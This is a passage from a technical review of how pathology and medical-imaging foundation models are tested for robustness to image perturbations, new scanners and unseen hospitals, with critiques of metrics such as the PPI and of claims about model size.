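The search method depends on the alteration. For pixel noise and stain changes, the toolbox can calculate which small adjustment raises the loss fastest. It takes a step in that direction, returns to the nearest permitted setting if the step exceeds the budget, and repeats. The toolbox can't do this calculation for rotation, cropping or JPEG compression, so it tries random settings and keeps the most harmful one. After the toolbox has altered every test image, the team computes the AUC and moves on to the next budget.

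This is a much harsher test than a change of scanner. Because the search uses the true labels, it lowers the predicted probability of tumour for tumour patches and raises it for healthy ones, so the AUC can fall below 0.5, the level of chance. Pixel-level alterations produced scores of about 0.4 to 0.6 averaged over all strengths, so some models must have ranked healthy patches above tumours at the stronger settings. A new scanner changes all its images in much the same way, whatever the diagnosis, and the AUC mostly held steady in the scanner tests by Thiringer and colleagues.

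If a model withstands the most harmful stain change that a worst-case search finds within a set limit, it should also withstand ordinary changes within that limit. This inference depends on the search coming close to the true worst case, which is less certain when it tries settings at random. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the change that caused the model to fail may never occur in a laboratory.

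In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) select reference conditions for staining with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard pair of dyes. They then simulate stains that match those measured conditions. Unlike a search for the worst case, this lets a laboratory relate a change in performance to a particular staining property.

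In the Warwick results, stain and colour changes gave scores of about 0.6 to 0.75, and blur, rotation, cropping and zooming gave about 0.8 to 1.0. These scores don't rank the alterations by clinical danger, because the team rescaled the strength of each alteration to run from 0 to 1. The strongest noise and the strongest rotation both count as 1, however rare or severe either would be in practice.

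### An average that mixes accuracy with robustness

The scores are values of the Perturbation Performance Index (PPI), which the Warwick team defines as the mean AUC over evenly spaced strengths of an alteration:

PPI = (1/L) Σ AUC(τₗ),

where L is now the number of strengths and τₗ is the l-th strength on the scale from 0 to 1. The team describes a PPI of 1 as perfect robustness. But the index doesn't compare a model's performance on altered images with its performance on the originals, as these two invented models show.

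| Strength of the alteration | AUC of model A | AUC of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Strongest | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| **Mean (PPI)** | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| **Loss from weakest to strongest** | **0.36** | **0.16** |

Both models have a PPI of 0.80, yet A loses more than twice as much AUC as B. A would be the better choice for a hospital whose images closely resemble the originals, but B would be better if the images were badly degraded. PPI can also be higher for the less stable model. A model with an AUC of 0.85 at every alteration strength has a PPI of 0.85, while one whose AUC falls evenly from 1.00 to 0.80 has a PPI of 0.90.

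If a larger encoder started from a higher AUC but lost more of it on altered images, the two effects would offset each other, and a plot of PPI against parameter count would look flat. Subtracting each model's AUC on unaltered images would separate the effects, but the Warwick paper plots PPI against size without this subtraction.

EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2-h and Phikon-v2 had the highest PPIs. Hibou-B, Hibou-L, Phikon and the two ResNets had the lowest, especially under pixel and stain alterations. Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 ranked at opposite ends even though both are ViT-L encoders of nearly the same size.

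### Holding out whole clusters of similar images

Altered images still show the same patients and tissue as the originals. To test the models on less familiar material, the Warwick team changed how it divided each dataset. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation randomly divides the images into five groups, trains a probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every group has served as the test set. Near-identical patches often end up in both the training and test sets, which inflates the scores.

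For the non-redundant version, the team uses k-means clustering to sort the embeddings within each class, tumour and non-tumour, into five clusters of similar patches. The team then assigns whole clusters to separate folds, so each fold tests the probe on tumour and non-tumour patches from regions of the embedding space that were missing from its training data. The difference between the AUC on these folds and the AUC on random folds measures how much this dissimilarity affects performance.

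On average, AUC fell by 0.02 on NCT and by 0.23 on PanNuke. Part of the PanNuke drop probably reflects an inflated starting AUC. Yajnik and colleagues note that the dataset's usual random splits put patches from the same patients and slides in both the training and test sets, which makes the task look easier than it is.

The small loss on NCT may be partly because its creators had already applied Macenko normalisation, which adjusts each image's stain colours to a common reference. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) reports that this adjustment made embeddings less specific to the slide they came from in every model, by 5.5% for CONCH and 20.5% for the image-and-text encoder PLIP. If stain differences play a smaller part in forming the clusters, the held-out cluster should differ less from the rest. Another possible explanation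 is that tumour on NCT is simply easy to recognise.

The losses also differed between models. Virchow2, UNI2-h, H-optimus-0 and H-optimus-1 lost about 0.07 on average, and their AUC varied fairly little from fold to fold. The Phikon and Hibou encoders and the ResNets lost more, up to 0.36, and their AUC varied more. The more robust group on this test therefore included two of the three large models. The team does not mention the third, Prov-GigaPath, in either group.

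Yajnik and colleagues treat these folds as approximating a model's use at other hospitals, but clusters in an embedding space need not correspond to hospitals. On PanNuke, one cluster might hold mostly tumours from a single organ, and a probe trained without it would then be tested on an unfamiliar organ rather than on images from an unfamiliar scanner. A model could perform well under one of these changes and poorly under the other.

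The paper also does not make clear which model's embeddings define the folds. Its one illustration uses Virchow2's embeddings of PanNuke, but the description of the method refers only to "feature embeddings". The choice of embeddings affects how the comparison between models should be interpreted.

If each encoder's own embeddings determined its folds, the models would be tested on different things. An encoder that groups patches by organ would be tested on an organ missing from the training folds, while one that groups them by stain would be tested on a missing stain. A smaller performance loss could then simply reflect an easier test.

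If Virchow2's embeddings were used to define the folds for every model, all the models would be tested on the same splits, but those splits would be hardest for Virchow2. The held-out patches would be chosen to lie far from the training patches in Virchow2's embedding space, and they may lie closer in another encoder's. Virchow2's good result would then be more impressive than it looks, and some of the other models' results would be less impressive than they look.

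Protein research, which has used non-redundant folds for longer, avoids this difficulty. *Insights into performance evaluation of compound-protein interaction prediction methods* (2022) describes folds in which no test protein is more than 40% or 90% similar to any training protein. Similarity is calculated from the protein sequences, so it doesn't depend on the model under test. For tissue, folds based on the hospital or the patient would have the same advantage.

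### How firm the plateau is

Across the four datasets, the correlation between parameter count and mean PPI ranged from 0.15 to 0.55. Yajnik and colleagues call this weak, but 14 models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, a measured value of 0.15 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.6, and a measured value of 0.55 with one from just above zero to more than 0.8. On the dissimilar folds, the correlation between parameter count and AUC was 0.22. Its p-value of 0.096 appears to have been calculated as if each model's results on the four datasets were independent. This correlation also uses the AUC itself rather than how much AUC was lost, so it has the same weakness as the PPI.

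A single correlation is a poor summary of a curve that rises and then flattens, so the team also drew a frontier through the best models at each size, using a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall. The frontier rose modestly, then flattened at about 300 to 600 million parameters. EXAONEPath, Phikon-v2, Virchow2 and UNI2-h lay on or near it, and the three models above 1 billion parameters did no better.

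A frontier of this kind is biased towards the sizes with the most models. Nine of the twelve pathology encoders have under 700 million parameters and three have more than 1 billion. If size made no difference and the scores varied at random, the best of the twelve would be one of the nine smaller models three times out of four. We would expect the flat stretch if size stopped mattering, but it could easily appear even if size had a modest benefit.

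For the dissimilar folds, the team estimated a slope of −0.16 AUC per tenfold increase in parameters above 600 million, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0. Going from Virchow2's 632 million parameters to 1.1 billion is only about a quarter of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale, so the slope amounts to a fall of about 0.04 in AUC over that range. One weak model could cause this, since the average would drop by 0.04 if two of the large models matched the mid-sized ones and the third scored 0.12 lower.

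The interval reaches zero, so the results are compatible with no decline, and the team's suggestion of "adverse returns" from further scaling goes beyond them. Oddly, the estimate also sits exactly at the interval's lower end. The team calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the slope each time. The odd result may reflect how few distinct models there were to draw, or it may be a misprint. Taken at face value, the interval rules out a gain from size above 600 million parameters. But the large models are three encoders of nearly identical size, two of them from one company, and redrawing the same few models can't show how other large encoders would have performed.

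The team also overstates the range of model sizes, which it puts at more than three orders of magnitude. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Histopathology Foundation Models for Ovarian Cancer Subtype Classification* (2024) reports that the billion-parameter encoders have just over 100 times as many parameters as a ResNet18, the smallest network in the Warwick comparison, so the range is about two orders of magnitude. Without the ResNets, the largest encoder is about 14 times the size of the smallest.

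Model size does not fully explain the rise at the lower end of the curve, because some of the gap between the ResNets and the pathology encoders comes from design and pretraining. Among the pathology encoders, EXAONEPath did as well as models several times its size.

The results still support a looser pattern, in which Virchow2 and UNI2-h did better than most of the smaller encoders on both kinds of test and no encoder above 1 billion parameters clearly beat them. Yajnik and colleagues also conclude that pretraining diversity, data quality and architecture are the main drivers of robustness. They did not vary any of these factors or measure how diverse each model's data were, so this part of their conclusion is a conjecture about why models of similar size differ.

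### A second test with worst-case noise

Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) compared 23 encoders on 16 tissue datasets in *THUNDER*. In a test similar to the Warwick test with pixel noise, they trained linear probes on twelve of the datasets, searched for the most harmful noise within a small limit on its size, and recorded how far the F1 score fell. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct. *THUNDER* reports the fall separately from the score on clean images, so its results avoid the main weakness of the PPI.

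The table lists results for the eleven pathology encoders that learned from images alone, ordered by the size of the fall. The parameter ranges for Phikon, Hibou-L and Hibou-B come from Yajnik and colleagues.

| Encoder | Parameters | F1 on clean images | Fall in F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 82.7 | 33.6 |
| UNI2-h | 681 million | 83.9 | 34.3 |
| Phikon | 80–300 million | 78.4 | 34.4 |
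| Midnight | not given | 82.9 | 36.3 |
| Hibou-L | 80–300 million | 81.2 | 40.0 |
| Virchow | 632 million | 80.2 | 41.0 |
| UNI | 307 million | 81.3 | 42.8 |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 81.4 | 44.2 |
| Phikon-v2 | 307 million | 76.5 | 45.6 |
| Hibou-B | 80–300 million | 78.0 | 52.8 |
| H-optimus-1 | 1.1 billion | 83.3 | 58.0 |

Virchow2 and UNI2-h again perform best, and here the large encoders are clearly worse. H-optimus-1 is nearly as accurate as UNI2-h on clean images but loses 24 more points under attack. This is stronger evidence than the Warwick slope against a benefit from going above 1 billion parameters, at least for this kind of noise.

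Size still explains only part of the order. H-optimus-0 and H-optimus-1 have the same number of parameters and come from the same developer, yet their drops differ by almost 14 points, more than the gap between H-optimus-0 and Virchow2. Phikon comes third here after doing badly in the Warwick tests, while Phikon-v2, one of the best models there, is near the bottom. Hibou is the only family with two sizes, and the larger model, Hibou-L, loses 13 points less than Hibou-B, though the two may not have had the same training data.

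Other results from Marza and colleagues suggest that this kind of attack is a poor guide to more ordinary changes. They also applied colour shifts, rotations and similar alterations without searching for the worst case, and measured how far the embeddings moved. Embeddings from encoders trained on images and text moved less than those from encoders trained on images alone, but the image-text encoders lost more accuracy under attack. The attack noise was tiny, and even when the limit on it was 23 times as large, an altered image looked the same as the original. A pathologist would therefore have no reason to reject the image, although a scanner would be unlikely to produce it.

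The evidence for a plateau in pathology therefore comes mostly from adversarial attacks. In the photograph models that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested, gains from size tailed off only under such attacks, and pathology encoders might behave the same way. The dissimilar folds are the only part of the Warwick study that does not involve an attack, and on them two of the three large models did about as well as the mid-sized ones.

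### Perturbation tests outside pathology

Most perturbation benchmarks for other kinds of medical image test vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about a scan, or segmentation models, which outline organs and lesions. The broadest, *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), applies 40 types of alteration to eight kinds of image. Twelve of the alterations are general, such as noise, blur and compression. The other 28 imitate faults of particular machines or procedures, including metal streaks in CT, ghosting in MRI, acoustic shadows in ultrasound and bubbles in endoscopy.

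Cui and colleagues defined severity levels that are easier to compare than the Warwick budgets. They used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and falls as the images diverge. For each alteration, the software looks for the setting that brings the index into a chosen range, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe. Noise and blur at the same level therefore change an image by about the same amount on this measure, although some alterations could not reach the most severe level. They report the drop from the score on clean images, so a high starting score does not count as robustness.

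On 500 questions about medical images, the general-purpose model Gemini-2.5-flash answered 67.0% correctly and lost 36.1 points when the images were altered. GPT-4o-mini fell about 6 points from 50.0%, so it scored well above Gemini on the altered images. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, lost 3.1 points. The Gemini figure is somewhat doubtful because the paper also reports an average drop of about 8 points for the most damaging alterations, and an average that low is unlikely to include a model that lost 36.

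These results don't directly show how model size affects robustness, because the benchmark doesn't include different sizes of the same model, and its five vision-language models differ in developer, training data and purpose. For the two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, the largest differences came from how the team had fine-tuned them. Nine of the 15 alterations that most damaged segmentation were specific to medical imaging, so a test limited to general noise and blur could miss much of the risk.

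*Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including several sizes from the same families. The models rated the quality of medical images from 1 to 5. The images came from MediMeta-C, a collection with seven kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. A good model should give damaged images lower ratings, so stable ratings are a fault in this task.

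Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.6% on average, while brightness changes lowered them by only 0.8%. The largest MedGemma model (27 billion parameters) responded most consistently to image damage. Greater size did not make the InternVL models robust, however. When the team added specks of noise to mammograms, the 8-billion-parameter version raised its ratings by 30.8% on one dataset and the 14-billion-parameter version by 31.4% on another, perhaps because the specks resembled calcifications.

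The closest match between model sizes came from changing the prompt. When it described a clean image as coming from an old device, the MedGemma versions with 4 and 27 billion parameters lowered their image quality ratings by 37.8% and 37.7%, respectively. Ouaari and colleagues infer that this weakness comes from the architecture or training, not the scale. However, this is a single comparison within one model family, and it tested quality ratings, not diagnoses. The parameter counts also include the language model, so a larger total doesn't necessarily mean a larger image encoder.

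Some tests alter the input without changing the pixels of any image. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), reversing the order of the images in an MRI task changed 22.1% of GPT-5.4's answers on one type of scan and 28.4% on another, mostly by swapping left and right. The same reversal changed 10.0% and 13.5% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers. Tests limited to noise and blur would not reveal this weakness, and it is not clear that a larger image encoder would fix it.

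In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), Imam, Marew and Yaqub, who created MediMeta-C, compared several medical versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They concluded that good accuracy on clean images does not guarantee robustness to altered ones. They made their own version more robust by fine-tuning it on a small number of examples.

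## Tests on hospitals and scanners left out of training

An altered image can only imitate a new hospital. Researchers can test domain generalisation more directly by training a classifier on slides from several hospitals and then testing it on slides from one that supplied no training data. In a leave-one-source-out test, they repeat this until every hospital has had its turn as the test site. With K hospitals, the result is

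M = (1/K) Σ Mₖ,

where Mₖ is the score at hospital k of a classifier trained on the other K − 1. The same design works for scanners.

Ordinary cross-validation gives higher scores than testing on unseen hospitals because it puts slides from every hospital in both the training and test sets. Suppose one laboratory's stain is unusually pale. A random split puts pale tumours and pale healthy tissue in the training set, so the classifier can learn what each looks like in that laboratory's colours. It has no such examples from a new hospital. Splitting one patient's tiles between the training and validation sets also inflates scores. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites earlier work in which this raised performance estimates by up to 41%.

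### Ten encoders at unseen hospitals and on unseen scanners

In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, Akebli and Della Mea (2026) at the University of Udine tested ten pathology encoders with 21.7 million to 1.1 billion parameters, using both random splits and leave-one-source-out tests. They kept each encoder frozen, trained the same small neural network on its embeddings, and did not correct for stain differences.

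Their easier dataset, SemiCOL, has 499 slides of bowel tissue from four hospitals and three scanner models, each labelled as tumour or benign. One hospital had scanned its 100 slides on two machines. When the team tested on slides from one of those machines, it removed the other machine's copies from the training set so that the same tissue never appeared in both the training and test sets.

With random splits, AUC on SemiCOL ranged from 0.990 to 0.999. No encoder's AUC changed by more than 0.007 at unseen hospitals or 0.010 on unseen scanners. Prov-GigaPath, one of the two largest encoders, declined the most on unseen scanners, where its sensitivity (the share of tumour slides it found) fell from 97.6% to 94.0%. But its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, which is only about nine slides in 499.

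This is a ceiling effect, in which every model scores so close to the maximum that the test can barely separate them. An encoder could lose much of the margin between tumour and benign slides on a new scanner and still rank nearly all of them correctly. The result is reassuring for a hospital that only wants to detect bowel tumours, but it helps little in determining which encoder is more robust.

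BEETLE, the harder dataset, has 583 usable breast cancer slides from five centres and seven scanner models. The task is to assign each of about 98,000 patches to one of four classes: invasive epithelium, non-invasive epithelium, necrosis (dead tissue) and everything else. Epithelium is the lining tissue where most breast cancers start, and it is called invasive once it has grown into the surrounding tissue. The table gives F1 averaged over the four classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

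| Encoder | Parameters | F1, random splits | F1, unseen centre | F1, unseen scanner | Fall, centre | Fall, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit-DINO | 21.7 million | 81.8 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Lunit-BT | 23.6 million | 78.9 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| CTransPath | 28 million | 82.6 | 69.8 | 65.4 | 12.9 | 17.2 |
| CONCH | 90 million | 83.4 | 74.9 | 69.1 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| Phikon-v2 | 307 million | 82.5 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 14.0 | 19.0 |
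| Hibou-L | 307 million | 85.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 13.1 | 19.5 |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 86.9 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| UNI2-h | 681 million | 85.9 | 78.0 | 71.4 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 86.5 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 8.9 | 14.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.1 billion | 84.4 | 73.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 17.0 |

F1 fell for every encoder, by 6.9 to 14.0 points at unseen centres and by 13.6 to 19.5 points on unseen scanners. AUC, on the same 100-point scale, fell by less than 4 points throughout. Most of the decline came from confusing non-invasive with invasive epithelium, a distinction that affects staging and treatment. The classifier built on Phikon-v2 misclassified 3.9% of non-invasive patches as invasive with random splits, 24.4% at unseen centres and 30.4% on unseen scanners. For Virchow2, the rates were 2.8%, 8.2% and 14.1%.

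### How much of the fall comes from the new source

Part of the fall in F1 may be unrelated to stains or scanners, because F1 also depends on how common a class is. Non-invasive patches make up 33% of patches from one scanner at Radboud University Medical Center and only 3% from another scanner there. On both scanners, a classifier might find 90% of non-invasive patches and mislabel 3% of other patches as non-invasive. Its F1 for the class would be about 92 on the first scanner and 63 on the second, although it recognises the tissue equally well on both. Random folds mostly avoid such extremes because each mixes slides from all sources.

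Average sensitivity over the four classes fell by 5.1 to 12.1 points at unseen centres. Sensitivity within a class doesn't depend on how common the class is, so differences in class frequency don't explain this loss.

Akebli and Della Mea conclude that a new scanner is harder for these models than a new centre, but BEETLE is not a reliable test of this. Three of its five centres each used only one scanner model, which no other centre used, so leaving out the centre and leaving out the scanner give the same training and test slides. The difference between the two averages therefore comes entirely from the other two centres, which had two scanners each. When the team held out one of those scanners, slides from the same centre's other scanner stayed in the training set, which should have made the test easier.

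The mix of classes could explain why unseen scanners looked harder than unseen centres. One of the held-out scanners had no invasive patches. If the scoring gave the missing class an F1 of zero, that alone would lower every encoder's average on unseen scanners by 2 to 3 points. Another scanner had only 36 necrosis patches among 9,277, so a few errors could greatly lower its necrosis score. Accuracy, which gives rare classes no extra weight, fell only 0.1 to 2.6 points more on unseen scanners than at unseen centres. Akebli and Della Mea warn that scanner and centre effects are not independent in such data. These problems affect all ten encoders in much the same way, so they matter less when comparing encoders.

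### A small fall from a low start

A small drop in F1 on unseen scanners does not always mean a high score on them. Lunit-BT, a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, lost 14.0 points, the smallest drop in the benchmark after Virchow2's. But it had the lowest score with random splits and the second lowest on unseen scanners. Hibou-L lost 5.6 points more than Lunit-BT and still scored a point higher on unseen scanners.

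Akebli and Della Mea call Lunit-BT more robust than Lunit-DINO, an encoder of nearly the same size trained on the same slides by a different method. Lunit-BT's F1 fell less, but Lunit-DINO had the higher F1 on both tests. A hospital choosing between encoders needs the final score, which is the performance it will get. It also needs the size of the drop, because a large drop means that scores published for familiar slides predict that performance poorly.

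The distinction also changes what BEETLE implies about size. Akebli and Della Mea see no clear correlation between parameter count and robustness, by which they mean the size of the fall. Their published scores support this, since the rank correlation between parameter count and the fall in F1 is about −0.3 for unseen centres and zero for unseen scanners. However, the rank correlation between parameter count and the final F1 is about 0.6 for centres and 0.7 for scanners. Larger encoders tended to do better at unseen sources mainly because they were already better on familiar ones. Ten encoders are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely.

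The advantage also doesn't continue above 1 billion parameters. Virchow2 had the highest F1 on every split, with UNI2-h and H-optimus-0 close behind. Prov-GigaPath started one point above CONCH, which has a twelfth as many parameters, and finished 1.7 points below it on both tests. The margins among the leaders are small, and the team trained with a single random seed. Some encoders' pretraining data may also have included BEETLE slides. Still, Virchow2 and UNI2-h were also among the best encoders in the perturbation tests by Yajnik and colleagues and by Marza and colleagues, so their good results don't depend on one kind of test.

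### The same slides on five scanners

To separate the effect of the scanner from that of the hospital, researchers have to scan the same slides on several machines. Thiringer and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute scanned their 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners. They trained classifiers on 825 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the American public collection, to predict tumour grade and the status of three receptors that guide treatment (ER, PR and HER2). They repeated the training on ten random splits of the TCGA slides and tested every classifier on the images from all five scanners.

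Besides matching single slides between scanners, the team tested whether the overall arrangement of patients stayed similar when the scanner changed. For each scanner, it computed the distance between every pair of patients' embeddings, then correlated these distances between scanners. H0-mini, with 86 million parameters, preserved the arrangement best, and Virchow, with 632 million, preserved it worst. The team also counted how many of a patient's nearest neighbours stayed the same on all five scanners. CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and H0-mini kept the most neighbours, and Virchow, Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 kept the fewest.

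The same developer trained UNI (307 million parameters) and UNI2-h (681 million) on images alone. UNI2-h did not consistently do better than UNI, even though it was larger and had more than three times as many pretraining slides. CTransPath, a 28-million-parameter model released in 2022, often had more stable embeddings than either. It was also among the best encoders for agreement between scanners on every task except HER2.

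Fleiss' kappa, which measures that agreement, was lowest for Phikon-v2 on HER2 and highest for CONCHv1.5 on ER. It can be misleading on HER2 because only 8.8% of the Stockholm patients were positive. The old ResNet trained on everyday photographs had fairly high agreement on HER2 despite a poor AUC, probably because it put nearly every slide in the majority class. High agreement is therefore a good sign only if the AUC is also decent, just as a small fall in F1 is a good sign only if the final score is decent.

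Virchow2 ranked first in the Udine study but near the bottom for stable neighbours in the Stockholm study. Both results can be right, because a classifier trained on slides from several scanners can largely ignore scanner differences that still affect the distances between embeddings. Thiringer and colleagues found that training a classifier reduced the scanner's effect on the predicted classes. The two teams also used different versions of Virchow2's embedding, with 1,280 numbers in Udine and 2,560 in Stockholm.

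Two-dimensional plots of embeddings are weaker evidence than any of these measures. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five encoders on lung slides and found that the embeddings visibly clustered by scanner for every encoder except UNI. But a training method designed to reduce scanner effects made UNI's results markedly more consistent too, so UNI was sensitive to the scanner even though the plot didn't show it.

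### How AUC can hold steady while probabilities shift

Suppose a new scanner moves every embedding by the same vector δ. A linear probe that computed σ(w·z + b) on the old scanner now computes

σ(w·(z + δ) + b) = σ(w·z + b + w·δ).

The term w·δ is the same for every slide, so it shifts all the scores equally. Their order and the AUC stay the same, but the probabilities change. The next table applies a shift of w·δ = −1 to six invented patients.

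| Patient | True grade | Probability of high grade, old scanner | Probability of high grade, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | high | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 3 | high | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 4 | low | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | low | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 6 | low | 0.10 | 0.04 |

On both scanners, every high-grade patient ranks above every low-grade one, so the AUC is 1. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the classifier finds all three high-grade cancers on the old scanner but only one on the new one. Lowering the threshold to 0.27 would restore perfect results, but the hospital would need slides with known grades from its own scanner to find that value. Real scanners don't shift every embedding by the same amount, so the ranking of some patients would likely change too.

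Thiringer and colleagues looked for such shifts by plotting each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its probability on another and drawing a smooth curve through the points. If the scanner made no difference, the curve would follow the diagonal, as it nearly did for the two Hamamatsu machines of the same model but not for most other pairs. The team gives no single figure for each encoder, so these results can't be used to rank the encoders precisely by calibration or to calculate a correlation with size. H0-mini did poorly on this test even though its embeddings were stable. The encoders with the highest AUCs, from the UNI and H-optimus families, did not have the most stable features, though the confidence intervals for AUC overlapped.

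Chest X-rays show the same contrast between measures. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes classifiers of several designs, each trained on one public collection and tested on others. F1 fell much more sharply than AUC. In an extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained on the NIH collection classified almost every X-ray from a different source as negative, with a sensitivity of 0.001 and a specificity of 0.999. No design was consistently robust, and how far performance fell depended more on the pair of collections than on the network.

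### Unseen slides from one hospital

In prostate cancer, pathologists assign each area of tumour a Gleason pattern, and the choice between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a patient is monitored or treated. Ebbert and Della Corte tested how well seven frozen encoders support this grading on slides outside the training set. They selected nine slides from nine patients, with detailed annotations and a good mix of patterns. They used a simple classifier that gave each patch the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. They first trained and tested it on patches from the same slide, then trained it on eight slides and tested it on the ninth.

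| Encoder | Parameters | Accuracy, same slide | Accuracy, unseen slide | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | about 85 million | 79.6% | 59.7% | 19.9 |
| Phikon | 86 million | 74.6% | 47.7% | 26.9 |
| Phikon-v2 | 300 million | 72.2% | 47.2% | 25.0 |
| UNI | 307 million | 76.7% | 51.9% | 24.8 |
| Virchow | 632 million | 71.5% | 50.8% | 20.7 |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 71.8% | 47.2% | 24.6 |
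| UNI2-h | 681 million | 71.5% | 47.6% | 23.9 |

Each gap in the table is the difference between the two accuracies. The paper lists a gap of 20.2 points for Virchow2, but the accuracies it reports, 71.8% and 47.2%, differ by 24.6 points. With this correction, Virchow2 has the fourth-smallest gap instead of the second-smallest.

Larger encoders had no advantage on unseen slides. HistoEncoder, one of the two smallest, was the most accurate by almost 8 points. It was trained only on prostate tissue, which suggests that training on the organ being tested can matter more than model size. But it also received patches of 512 by 512 pixels rather than the 224 by 224 given to the others, and the extra context may have helped. Phikon-v2 scored within half a point of Phikon, although it has more than three times as many parameters and was trained on over ten times as many tiles. The two also differ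 in pretraining method.

All nine slides came from Radboud, so this test measures how much accuracy the encoders lose on unseen patients from the same hospital. With only nine slides, a single difficult one can move an encoder's mean accuracy by several points, and the median accuracy per slide was about 70% to 80%, far above the mean. The small gaps between the general-purpose encoders therefore mean little. Virchow2 tied for the lowest accuracy on these unseen slides, although it has the highest robustness index of the six models with a published value, meaning that its embeddings reflect biology more strongly relative to hospital than those of the other five. No encoder in the comparison has a billion parameters.

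### The nearest equivalents in radiology

No radiology study appears to have tested finished classifiers built on several sizes of one medically pretrained encoder, up to a billion parameters, at hospitals left out of training. Mustafa and colleagues tested different sizes on data from new sources, but their networks were small and mid-sized and were pretrained on everyday photographs.

FOMO25, a brain MRI competition, comes closest to testing whether larger models do better on scans from hospitals left out of training. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports on 19 models from 16 teams. The teams fine-tuned their models on 21 scans from India for detecting infarcts (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply), 23 from India for outlining meningiomas (a type of brain tumour), and 200 from Boston for estimating age. The organisers then tested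 every model on scans from several Danish hospitals. Small models were competitive, and neither larger size nor longer pretraining reliably improved results.

The entries differed in design, pretraining method and fine-tuning, so a benefit from size could have gone unnoticed. Some tasks were also so hard that nearly all the models did poorly, a floor effect that makes the models difficult to compare. Among the ten models restricted to a common pretraining collection, the best Dice score for meningiomas was 26 out of 100, and four models scored below 5. For infarcts, AUC ranged from 0.44, which is below chance, to 0.79, so the models are easier to compare on that task.

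*From 100,000+ images to winning the first brain MRI foundation model challenges* (Gordaliza, Banus and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that came first in one track of FOMO25 and in another contest. Its models were a tenth the size of competing transformers, but they also used a convolutional U-Net and built-in knowledge of brain anatomy. The result therefore shows that a small model can win, but not that a larger version would have performed no better.

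In *Big, Bright, or Invisible*, Chevli, Brandt and colleagues (2026) compared ten frozen encoders on three chest CT collections, including 3,001 scans from a Munich hospital whose data no encoder had been trained on. But they trained the classifiers separately on each collection, so the classifiers tested on Munich scans had also been trained on scans from that hospital. No encoder was best throughout, and CT-SSG, a lightweight network trained with diagnostic labels, performed about as well as most of the others. Performance varied much more between findings than between encoders. Every encoder detected devices and fluid fairly well, and all did poorly on small, faint lesions. Chevli and colleagues attribute this weakness to condensing a whole scan into one embedding rather than to limited model capacity, but their comparison doesn't vary capacity on its own, so that explanation remains untested.

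Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, tested X-ray classifiers at other institutions. The advantage of DINOv3 pretraining with images of 512 by 512 pixels carried over to those sites, but the main encoders they compared were all similar in size, with 86 to 89 million parameters. A frozen DINOv3 encoder with 7 billion parameters did worse than these smaller encoders did when fully fine-tuned. Because size and fine-tuning changed together, that comparison can't show whether the larger encoder would do better if both were trained the same way.

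*Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) introduces CheXFound, a ViT-L that outperformed other encoders on several X-ray collections outside its pretraining data. Its developers expected the 1.1-billion-parameter ViT-g to generalise better if it were pretrained on more data, but they did not test this.

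## Measurements of how strongly models encode the hospital

Test results from an unseen hospital depend on the task and the classifier as well as the encoder, so several teams have examined the embeddings directly. They check whether an image's closest neighbours in the embedding space tend to share its disease or its hospital. All the results below come from tissue slides, so they don't show how strongly X-ray, CT or MRI encoders encode the hospital.

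### Counting an image's neighbours

Take a tile of tumour tissue from hospital A and find the tiles with the most similar embeddings. Some of these neighbours say little about what the encoder has picked up. Another tumour tile from hospital A could be close because of its disease or because of its stain, and a healthy tile from hospital B shares neither with the first tile. The informative neighbours are tumour tiles from hospital B (SO, for same disease, other hospital) and healthy tiles from hospital A (OS, for other disease, same hospital). The robustness index (RI) is the share of informative neighbours that are SO:

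RI = SO / (SO + OS).

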